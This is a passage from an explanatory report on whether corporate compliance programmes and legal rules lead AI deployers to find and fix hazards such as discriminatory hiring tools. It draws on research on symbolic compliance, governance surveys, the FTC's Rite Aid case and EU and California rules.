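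The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted its results. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, so a company was more likely to attract the city's attention by publishing a flawed audit than by publishing nothing.

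The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find such evidence, given how it had chosen the 32 companies. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

The city's general approach has since become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, has run the department for ten months with more money, more staff and a new research division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and the firm advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. The law itself seems unchanged. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)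 described its requirements in August and mentioned no amendment and no employer that had paid a penalty. It warned employers not to assume the risk was low because enforcement had been quiet.

A greater chance of a fine would discourage employers from withholding audits, but it would also give them another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover their tools. The retailer could tell recruiters to consider other factors and then take down its audit. To test that claim, the department would have to see how recruiters use the tool. It has told the Comptroller that it will use more interviews and demonstrations, which could show whether anyone reads the applications that the tool rejects.

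## Do compliance programmes change conduct or only produce paper?

Some compliance programmes change what companies do, but researchers have found little evidence that a written code or a training course achieves much by itself. The more successful programmes made a particular person or group answerable for results, or operated where regulators inspected often. Most of the research concerns job discrimination in the United States, and the rest covers privacy, pollution, workplace safety and competition law. None of these studies measured a programme at a company that deploys AI, so they offer only indirect evidence about what would help women who apply to the retailer.

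### How a policy comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of symbolic compliance by studying how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work without defining it or saying how employers could show they had complied. Employers responded by adopting visible measures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel staff recommended these measures to one company after another, until the measures seemed like something any responsible employer would have. Lawyers then cited them in court as evidence of fairness, and judges began to accept that evidence.

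Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law is meant to control end up shaping what it requires. Favourable rulings encourage more employers to adopt the same measures, whether or not those measures reduce discrimination. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book about the theory, describes the result as measures that seem to forbid discrimination but hardly reduce it.

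If the retailer followed this pattern, it would answer a rejected applicant's lawsuit by pointing to its AI fairness policy and its review committee. A judge who took these as proof of fairness might never ask why the hiring tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to see who won. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion. They counted a judge as deferring to a company's policy or procedure if the judge treated it as a sign of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

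In one such case, from 1984, an appeal court faulted a dismissed worker for not using the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In another, an employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the person she accused. The judge wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

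Judges deferred to the measures more often as they spread. In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the figure rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. The table converts Krieger and colleagues' estimates into the probability of at least a partial victory for an employee who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of one.

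| How the judge treated one policy or procedure | Employee's chance of winning something |
|---|---|
| Did not rely on it | 50% |
| Accepted it without examining whether it worked | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 99% |

An employer gained almost as much from a policy the judge never examined as from one the judge examined and approved. But the policy may not have caused the victory, because a judge who had already decided for the employer could cite it as justification. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the association between policies and employer victories was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also appeared in rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences against the employee.

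Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, or when they were ruling on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motive. A disparate impact claim over a hiring tool depends on pass rates, which a judge can observe, so the retailer's fairness policy might carry less weight with the court. But the applicant would first have to obtain the data, and the Workday ruling lets a company withhold some of its analysis.

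A formal procedure can affect what a court thinks a company knew. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) describes a case in which an employee of the supermarket chain Publix told three managers informally that she was being harassed. Because she had not used the channels named in the company's policy, an appeal court held that the company did not know about the harassment. A deployer might try the same argument if it had a form for reporting AI hazards and an analyst sent an email instead. The argument would be weak in the retailer's case, since the analyst wrote to the head of personnel, who was responsible for the tool.

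### The threat that lawyers exaggerated

Lawyers' warnings about legal risk also influence which measures companies adopt. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) examines a legal theory that lets US workers sue, in limited circumstances, if their employer fired them without good cause. The paper estimates the real risk to employers from published cases in six states and finds a "striking disparity" between that risk and the warnings in personnel and law journals.

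According to Krawiec, personnel journals and journals for practising lawyers overstated how often workers sued and how often they won. One article referred to "the explosion of wrongful discharge litigation", though the research organisation RAND had put the annual cost of jury trials over such dismissals at $2.56 per worker. Academic law reviews gave a more balanced account, which suggests that the exaggeration depended partly on who was writing and for whom.

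Krawiec, drawing on the legal scholars Langevoort and Rasmussen, gives several reasons why lawyers might overstate a risk. They can charge more for containing a serious danger than a minor one. Clients notice when a lawyer misses a risk but can't easily tell when a warning was unnecessary. Lawyers may also sincerely believe their own warnings, because people tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them.

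An exaggerated warning could still make people safer. In the worked example about the cost of testing, the company tests only if it thinks its chance of escaping liability is below 37.5%. A lawyer who overstated the danger of a lawsuit might persuade it to test. The effect on safety depends on which precaution the lawyer recommends. For wrongful dismissal, the journals typically recommended standard procedures for evaluating and firing staff, which might make dismissals fairer. They also recommended handbook clauses stating that the employer could fire anyone at will, which protected only the employer.

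Advice that overstates the legal protection a compliance programme offers can become self-fulfilling. Krawiec describes a study by Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger of articles on grievance procedures published between 1964 and 1989, in which personnel and legal writers overstated how well these procedures would protect an employer in court. Many employers adopted the procedures, and courts later treated them as evidence of compliance. Law firms' articles for AI deployers could have the same effect if enough companies follow them before courts decide what reasonable care with AI requires.

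Fear of discovery may also have changed company training. In a 1992 case against the grocery chain Lucky Stores, a judge admitted managers' remarks about gender stereotypes as evidence of discrimination. The managers had made the remarks at a company meeting after a consultant asked for an example of a stereotype. By 2001, McLaughlin and Merchasin were advising employers in the *National Law Journal* to make their training "jury worthy" and to avoid discussing prejudices or stereotypes.

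An employer that took this advice would stop creating a record of its managers' prejudices, but its trainers could no longer discuss those prejudices. It is unclear how much was lost, because frank sessions had caused angry arguments and there was little evidence that they made managers fairer. A deployer's red team would lose more under a similar rule, because its purpose is to find and describe faults.

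### Codes, training and violations

Krawiec argues that American law rewards compliance programmes without good evidence that they work. Under federal guidelines adopted in 1991, a convicted company could cut its fine by up to 60% if it had an effective programme. The guidelines created a lot of work for advisers, but judges granted the reduction to only two organisations between 1994 and 2001. Yet in a survey of ethics officers in 2000, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics.

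Krawiec sees two dangers in this. A company that profits from breaking the law can pay lawyers and consultants to copy the visible parts of a good compliance programme, and carry on breaking it. An honest company must pay for the same work, whether or not it needs it, because it would look careless otherwise.

The evidence Krawiec reviewed was sparse. More than 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code. But when Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they could not give specific examples of a code changing their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. Bezrukova and Jehn reviewed 20 studies of diversity training and found that it often made people more aware of diversity but had seldom been shown to change how they acted. Bezrukova and Jehn thought it was too soon to draw firm conclusions.

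Krawiec found only three large studies that compared whole programmes with companies' records of breaking the law, and none showed that the programmes reduced violations. Mathews examined 485 corporations and the actions that four federal regulators took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found "little relationship" between codes of conduct and violations.

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) studied workplace safety violations and also found no benefit. Companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeated violations, the kind that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers speculated that companies were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement or limit liability. Another possibility is that companies set up programmes because regulators had caught them.

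The average effect can be weak when some programmes work and others exist only on paper, so these results don't prove that compliance programmes are useless. McKendall and colleagues also left out one of the recommended measures, which is to make a particular person responsible for the programme. Later research on discrimination suggests that this may be one of the most important measures.

### Making someone answerable for a number

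Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared several kinds of diversity programme in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They surveyed 708 private workplaces about when each had adopted each programme, and matched the answers to workforce figures the workplaces had reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. This let them compare each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, so lasting differences between companies could not account for the result.

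Training managers about diversity and evaluating them on it did the least to increase the share of women and black people in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when a company made a committee, manager or department responsible for diversity. After a company set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%.

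These are changes in odds, so the absolute gains could be small. If black women held 2% of the management jobs at a company, a 27% rise in the odds would bring their share to about 2.5%. Still, training also worked better at companies that had made someone responsible, perhaps because a committee can check a year later whether managers did what the course taught.

A company that appoints a committee may already have decided to promote more women, and a comparison over time can't fully rule that out. The study also measured who held management jobs, not discrimination itself. It is still stronger evidence than employees' opinions of a code, because it followed an outcome at hundreds of workplaces for three decades.

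It is harder to tell how much measurement contributed. Krieger and colleagues point to agreements between employers and federal officials that set goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. These agreements were effective, but they combined measured goals with outside officials who could check them, so their success doesn't show what goals would achieve alone. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the agreements in January 2025.

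If the retailer makes its head of recruitment answerable for the gap between men's and women's pass rates, that person has to obtain the figures, find out why they differ and report whether a fix worked. An ethics course doesn't require anyone to do these things. But the retailer would have to measure the gap at the cutoff it uses, not at the median score, as in some of New York's audits.

Regular measurement also creates the records that cautious lawyers worry about. If counsel moves the pass rates into a privileged file, the head of recruitment is still responsible for the gap but can't tell whether it is closing.

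### When a lawyer can stop a launch

The best argument for putting lawyers in a compliance programme is that they can stop a project that other people can only object to. If the retailer requires legal approval for every new hiring tool, counsel can withhold it until someone compares the pass rates. The head of personnel might ignore an analyst's email but would find it harder to ignore a lawyer's written warning that the company could lose a discrimination case. If managers overrule the lawyer and break the law, the lawyer may have to take the matter to the board.

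Employees may also tell a lawyer things they would not put in a report. An engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result can tell counsel in confidence, though the privilege belongs to the company. Without a lawyer, the programme would have to persuade the engineer to trust a hotline or the manager's own superior.

These powers help applicants only if the lawyer uses them to ask about harm. Meta's legal staff had a chance to ask about harm when they reviewed the company's chatbot rules on conversations with children, and they approved the rules.

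Parker, Rosen and Nielsen (2009), in *The Two Faces of Lawyers*, used survey and interview evidence about Australian businesses to ask whether companies that get more professional advice comply more with the law, or whether seeking advice from lawyers instead goes together with an adversarial, game-playing attitude to regulators.

Their findings give little support to the assumption that more legal advice means more compliance. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the study raises the possibility that lawyers make clients more willing to accept legal risk and take a "gamester approach to law and regulation". A New York employer might be taking that approach if it told recruiters to glance at other factors so that the bias audit law no longer covered its tool.

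Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already sees regulators as opponents is likely to consult its lawyers more often, and a company under investigation has little choice but to consult them. Jotwell also cautions that this is a single study, confined to Australian consumer and competition law. Discrimination law may give lawyers a stronger reason to recommend repairs, because an employer can lose a disparate impact case even if it intended no harm.

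A survey would not easily detect the launches that lawyers prevented. A fair test would follow similar projects at companies that require legal approval and companies that don't, and count how many each group changed or cancelled. It would then have to check whether the systems launched by the first group did less harm than those launched by the second.

### Inspectors and the companies they watch

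Environmental regulation provides better evidence that outside scrutiny matters. Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Among facilities that had publicly committed to policing themselves, they examined which ones then complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

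The study was large and used regulators' records, but the regulators had not assigned inspections at random. It also covered facilities that inspectors could visit, under a law with established permits and limits. Scrutiny of a hiring tool can be much weaker, as in New York, where the city mostly waited for complaints.

Even regular inspections affect people inside the same organisation differently. Gray and Silbey observed safety practices at several sites and found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. The retailer's analyst might welcome an inspector who asks for the pass rates, having already failed to stop the launch. Counsel might see the same visit mainly as a source of evidence for a lawsuit. A programme that lets only counsel speak to the inspector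 could therefore lose some of the benefit of inspection.

### Does the law have to be clear?

Edelman's theory implies that vague laws encourage symbolic compliance, because companies can decide for themselves what counts as compliance. Research on privacy suggests that this isn't always true. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Many described their work as meeting customers' expectations, not just following rules.

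The privacy officers attributed this partly to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency with broad power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. Companies couldn't predict exactly what the agency would object to, so they hired experienced people who could anticipate problems and gave them influence over business decisions. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also made poor protection embarrassing and expensive. On this account, a vague law can produce a serious programme if companies expect someone to enforce it.

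Waldman, a law professor who applied Edelman's theory to privacy, interviewed engineers as well as lawyers and privacy staff, and reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) reported that the commitments privacy officers described had often not reached the people who designed the products. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argued that companies were treating paper trails, training and impact assessments as if they were privacy protection. Software vendors were selling products that reduced legal duties to checklists, which a company could complete without changing what it collected.

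Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, who could describe the best programmes and had reason to think well of their own. The engineers Waldman interviewed could describe what reached them, but they might not know that a privacy officer had stopped a project earlier. Together, the interviews show that a programme can look convincing to people at the top of a company while its engineers barely notice it, but they did not measure how much personal data companies collected or leaked.

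The same dispute exists in discrimination law. Krawiec described Sturm's case studies of Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot, which had each developed their own ways to reduce discrimination or to keep and promote women and minorities. Sturm concluded that good solutions have to fit the workplace and that the law should leave room for them. Krawiec accepted the findings about those companies but doubted that others would use the same freedom equally well, especially when many courts approved a policy merely because it existed.

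A law could be flexible about methods and still precise about results. It might let the retailer choose how to repair its hiring tool but require it to publish the tool's pass rates for men and women at the cutoff it actually uses. New York's law instead specified the calculation but let employers decide whether the law covered them. No study described here compared clear and vague laws under otherwise similar conditions, so there is less evidence for clear laws than for inspections or for naming someone responsible.

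In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst applied this research to proposals that companies assess the social harm of an AI system before they use it. Only the company has the information to do this properly, so regulators depend on its cooperation. Selbst expected companies' concern with profit and liability to make early changes to the systems difficult, at least at first. But policymakers could learn what companies had considered from even imperfect assessments, and use that to write better rules later. Regulators can learn this only if they can read the assessments, so they have a reason to require a version that a company can't withhold as legal advice.

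## What do AI governance programmes at deployers do in practice?

In surveys, most companies that use AI have adopted a policy on it and put someone in charge. Fewer show signs of assessing their systems, and it is hard to find figures on how many systems companies changed or withdrew because of a test. Unlike the research on discrimination and pollution, these surveys cover AI deployers directly, but they mostly record what companies report about themselves. Some of the organisations behind the surveys also sell governance services.

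### Who runs the programme

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that 77% of respondents' organisations were already working on AI governance. It used a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The IAPP mainly reaches privacy professionals, so the sample probably favours companies that take governance seriously. Fuelle works for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

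Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance at 22% of the organisations, legal and compliance teams at another 22%, and IT departments at 17%. The most senior person working on AI governance reported to the general counsel at 23% of the organisations, more often than to any other executive.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of business leaders that Stanford's researchers ran with McKinsey, a consultancy that also advises companies on AI. Legal departments had the main responsibility for AI governance at only 6% of the organisations, but the survey counted risk and compliance teams separately, at 19%. Together they make up 25%, close to the IAPP's figure for legal and compliance combined. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told the trade publication AdExchanger that "there isn't a consistent model yet".

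Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that privacy or ethics and compliance teams are probably better suited than IT to lead the work. They rely partly on how confident people felt about complying with the EU's AI Act. About 67% felt confident where the privacy team was in charge, compared with 36% where IT was. But IT staff may be less confident because they know which checks nobody has done. At the retailer, a privacy officer could feel sure of the hiring tool without having seen the pass rates for men and women.

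In the same survey, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. A board at one of these companies might hear that a committee had met but not whether any system had improved.

### How far companies go beyond a policy

Stanford HAI found that the share of organisations without any responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

Companies' public documents show less activity. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, chosen mainly for their size and their industry's exposure to AI risks. A language model processed each company's documents and recorded only clearly stated practices. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

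| What the company reported | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Even the 28% overstates how many companies reported testing a system, because staff can complete an impact assessment by answering a questionnaire, without running the system. Only 28.7% of the 836 companies that reported an assessment also reported a policy on human oversight, which would normally set out who may step in when something goes wrong.

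The study found that 72% of companies don't report any AI impact assessments. Thomson Reuters' summary of the findings says that they "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the study didn't establish. If the retailer tested its hiring tool under privilege and published nothing, it would look the same in this data as a company that had never tested. Lawyers' advice to disclose little therefore makes it harder to tell which companies are careful.

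In Stanford HAI's survey, the share of companies actively reducing the risk of inaccurate output rose from 55% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, while the share doing so for equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%. The share that considered fairness a relevant risk also fell, from 34% to 30%. Fairness matters less to a company that uses AI only to forecast stock levels, so these figures don't show how many employers neglect it. But the difference is consistent with companies' incentives, because a system's mistakes hurt the company that uses it, whereas an unfair hiring tool mostly harms rejected applicants.

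A quarter of the organisations said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. That is encouraging, but it is the respondents' own impression. Only 8% reported any incident in either year, and a company that doesn't monitor its systems may not notice incidents. Among those that reported incidents, the share that rated their response as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. They may have handled incidents worse, faced harder ones, or judged themselves more honestly.

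A 2026 poll by ISACA, an association that sells training and certification, found similar doubts. According to *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Only 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect.

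### How four companies describe their programmes

The case studies that Fuelle and Sentinella collected show what the more developed programmes look like, at least on paper. Mastercard screens its AI projects and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or its reputation. A council of senior leaders reviews projects that could be high risk and advises on specific steps to reduce the risks. The company's core governance team includes lawyers, compliance officers and data scientists, and it brings in other specialists when needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer if a project might infringe someone's rights.

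Boston Consulting Group built its own software to track the risks of AI projects for itself and its clients. Consultants make a first assessment before a project begins and a full one if it goes ahead. Legal, security, data protection and engineering specialists enter risks and safeguards in the same system, and the executives in charge of a project can see changes as they happen. Many lawyers would worry about how much a plaintiff could learn from such a record. But it should let engineers read about risks that lawyers identified, whereas a privileged report with a short distribution list might not reach them.

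TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, lets any employee join a team that looks for faults in AI systems and proposes fixes. The company says it doesn't release tools until this testing has shown them to be safe. Hundreds of people could in principle learn about a fault this way, whereas Eichen and colleagues recommend that as few people as possible read a legal red-teaming report.

Randstad, a recruitment company, is closest to the retailer's situation. Its legal and data protection department noticed possible legal problems with AI in 2018 and brought in the IT department. Together they wrote AI principles in 2019. The legal department still runs the programme, with one committee for strategy and another for ethical questions. Randstad's lawyers seem to have started the work, which gives some support to the view that lawyers make companies look for problems.

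All four accounts come from the companies themselves, and none gives the number of systems that failed a test, went back for repair or never launched. They therefore don't show whether Randstad's lawyers, for example, prevented a lot of discrimination or wrote principles that recruiters rarely read.

### Why documents often fail the people who need them

Even a company that wants good records can struggle to produce them. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence of how people use such documents. Both authors work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation. Most of the people in the studies build AI systems, so the findings apply less directly to a deployer that buys one.

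The frameworks' designers expect documents to reduce harm in four main ways. The next user can learn from a document what a system is for and where it fails. Teams with different expertise can use it to discuss the same risk. Answering its questions can make the writer think about who might get hurt. And having to explain a decision can lead people to take more care over it, while the written explanation gives new staff and auditors a record.

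Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that any of this improves results. Researchers had tested 26 of the 37 frameworks only by filling them in for an example, and had not evaluated four at all. Only seven studies looked at practitioners in their own workplaces.

In one experiment, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to mention ethical problems without prompting. Those without it often spotted similar problems once a researcher asked. But both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. At the retailer, a form with a question about discrimination might prompt the analyst to compare the pass rates, but someone would still have to decide what to do about them.

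The obstacles to documenting AI systems were mostly ordinary. Staff earned promotion by building products rather than documenting them. Under pressure, they copied text from documents about other systems or left questions blank. One early documentation framework took two to three hours to complete, not counting time spent gathering the information. Staff who waited until a project was over had often forgotten the reasons for their choices. In one study, fewer than 30% of the documents that developers had published with their models contained any test results.

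Some documents were also hard to understand. In one study, many non-technical staff who used a model's documentation to assess its risks could not correctly identify what the model was for. Deployers have the added difficulty that they usually can't ask the developer in person what a confusing passage means.

Other staff understood the risks but lacked the power to act on them. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which practitioners knew that racial identity is complicated, but their organisation still had them sort people into fixed, separate categories. Business demands largely determined what went into the documents.

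Winecoff and Bogen also think staff may avoid writing down harms because the document could cause legal or publicity problems if outsiders saw it. They call this plausible but cite no study showing that it happens. Sparse documentation of harms is weak evidence that a lawyer interfered, since lack of time, training or authority could also cause it.

Later surveys suggest these obstacles remain. Stanford HAI found that 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main barrier to responsible AI in 2025, up from 51% the year before, and 48% named a shortage of resources. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only 12% of companies reported structured AI training across the organisation.

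### What Rite Aid never tested

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition technology, bought from two vendors, in hundreds of its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the system found a possible match with someone on the company's watchlist, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

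The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had never tested the technology's accuracy before using it, and had not asked the first vendor whether anyone else had. In its contract, the vendor made no promises about accuracy and took no responsibility for misidentification, which would have given a careful buyer good reason to run a test.

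After a pilot, an internal Rite Aid presentation recommended expanding the programme. The only risk it listed was "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance", which concerned the company's reputation rather than harm to the people its cameras watched. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not assess the chance that an innocent customer would lose access to a pharmacy, suffer public humiliation or face wrongful arrest.

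A basic review of the alerts would have revealed the problem. In about eight months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the matched person to the watchlist. A single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Employees recorded thousands of false matches despite having no proper system for tracking them. The FTC added that Rite Aid later adopted technology that let employees report a "bad match" but did not make sure they did so.

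Rite Aid investigated at least one serious mistake, in which the system matched a Black woman to a watchlist photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the error. The FTC alleged that the company still did not change its policies to reduce the risk to women and to people of particular races, and had not measured whether the system made more mistakes about them. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

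A 2010 order had required Rite Aid to run an information security programme and keep documents about its compliance. In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that the company had not kept written records of the programme and had not handed over documents, including some that contradicted or cast doubt on its compliance.

Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. It had to stop using facial recognition for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). The privacy group EPIC, in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, welcomed the order's requirements that the company notify consumers, obtain independent assessments and delete data. The order also set conditions for using similar systems, and required the company to stop using any whose risks to consumers it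 couldn't control.

The FTC treated the missing tests as part of the violation, much as a court might treat a failure to test as negligence, so it did not need a damaging email to bring this case. When a regulator punishes failure to test, companies profit less from ignorance than in the worked example about the cost of testing. But Rite Aid's victims, unlike most rejected applicants, knew something had happened, because employees confronted them.

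### Signs that a board member or inspector could check

The US Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors is a useful starting point for judging a programme. Under the September 2024 version, prosecutors ask three basic questions: whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They also ask whether a company tests its AI to check that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct bad decisions.

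The guidance is for criminal investigations, but a director of the retailer or a New York City inspector could adapt its questions. Both should ask to see examples, because a manager can easily describe a procedure that nobody follows.

| What to ask for | Encouraging answer at the retailer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| The report that the engineers received | It gives both pass rates, the likely cause and a proposed fix | They received an instruction to lower the cutoff |
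| A list of every test, and its result | The bad results are there, including the 35% for women | The file holds only successful tests |
| Findings still open, with dates and names | The gap in pass rates has an owner and a deadline | Someone closed it with the note "under review" |
| A launch that someone stopped or changed | Personnel delayed the hiring tool for repairs | Nobody can remember one |
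| The test that followed a repair | New applications show a smaller gap | The vendor reported that it had fixed the problem |

The engineers' copy matters because spoken advice can get lost, as it sometimes did after cyberattacks. An inspector can check whether the advice reached the engineers by asking one of them why the cutoff changed. Counsel may refuse to show an inspector a privileged report, but an inspector with the power to demand the applications and the tool's decisions can calculate the pass rates without it. A director is in a better position to see the report, because the privilege belongs to the company the director helps to run.

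An inspector needs a source other than the reports, such as the testing company's invoices, to check whether staff record bad results as reliably as good ones. If the testing company billed the retailer for eight tests and the file holds six reports, someone should explain the other two tests. Rite Aid's alert logs could have served the same purpose, since they contained evidence of mistakes that the company had made little effort to count.

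Prosecutors ask what a company regularly reports to its management and board about audit findings and progress in correcting them. The share of findings closed is an obvious measure, but it is easy to inflate. Suppose the retailer had 20 findings and closed 18, or 90%. If it closed five of those by deciding to accept the risk, it repaired only 13, or 65%. If the two open findings include the gap between men and women, even a 90% closure rate would do little for the women who applied. A director should therefore look at the oldest and most serious findings before the percentage.

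Prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns have stopped or changed any deals, and a director can ask the same about AI launches. A company with few AI systems might have no example for innocent reasons. But if the retailer's committee has approved 40 tools without changing any, a director should ask what would make a tool fail review. It also helps to know who can stop a launch.

After a repair, the retailer needs to test the tool again with enough applicants to detect a change. Suppose the hiring tool passed 35% of women before the vendor adjusted it, and then passes 44 of 100 women in a new set of applications. With so few applicants, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 34%, which would mean no improvement. With the same pass rate among 1,000 women, the margin would shrink to about three points, and the retailer could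 be fairly sure that the repair had helped. The retailer should also test men again, because the gap remains if the adjustment raises both pass rates equally. It should repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updates the tool.

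## Which legal rules reward companies for finding and fixing hazards?

Few current rules leave a company better off if it finds, records and fixes a hazard than if it never looks. In the worked example about the cost of testing, the careful company paid $250,000 and the one that never looked paid $120,000, so a useful rule must make it more expensive not to look or less expensive to find and fix hazards. Laws that require records could do the first, but the main ones for AI deployers don't expressly require companies to compare pass rates, which is what the retailer's applicants need. A Texas law protects companies that find violations, apparently even if they never fix them. The best evidence that a rule of this kind can reduce harm comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

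### Records that the law requires

When the law requires companies to keep a record, not having one is illegal, so a careful company has less reason to regret keeping one. The benefit depends on what the record must contain.

Hiring tools generally count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Article 26 requires an employer that uses one to follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the tool threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the tool. A European retailer that received the analyst's email might well have to stop using its tool. But this duty depends on what the employer has noticed, so it achieves little if the monitoring is too limited to reveal the gap.

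Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to write an assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and what the deployer will do about it, and the deployer must notify the authorities of the results. The rule applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants would have to write an assessment, but an ordinary retailer that screens job applicants would not. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring tools, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

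California's privacy regulations require a company to assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as hiring. The company must describe the possible harms, its safeguards and its decision whether to go ahead, and it must review the assessment at least every three years. An executive must attest to the state's privacy agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the assessment. The agency and the attorney general can demand the full report.

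The regulations list unlawful discrimination as a harm that companies may consider, but they don't expressly require an employer to compare pass rates. Another provision gives the retailer a reason to compare them. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), companies must normally offer people either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works "without unlawfully discriminating". An employer would find it hard to rely on that exemption without testing the tool.

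Employers can also avoid the California rules on automated decisions by keeping people involved, because the rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a human reviewer understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter's glance at an application would not be enough, but the employer is still the first to judge whether its review meets the test, as in New York.

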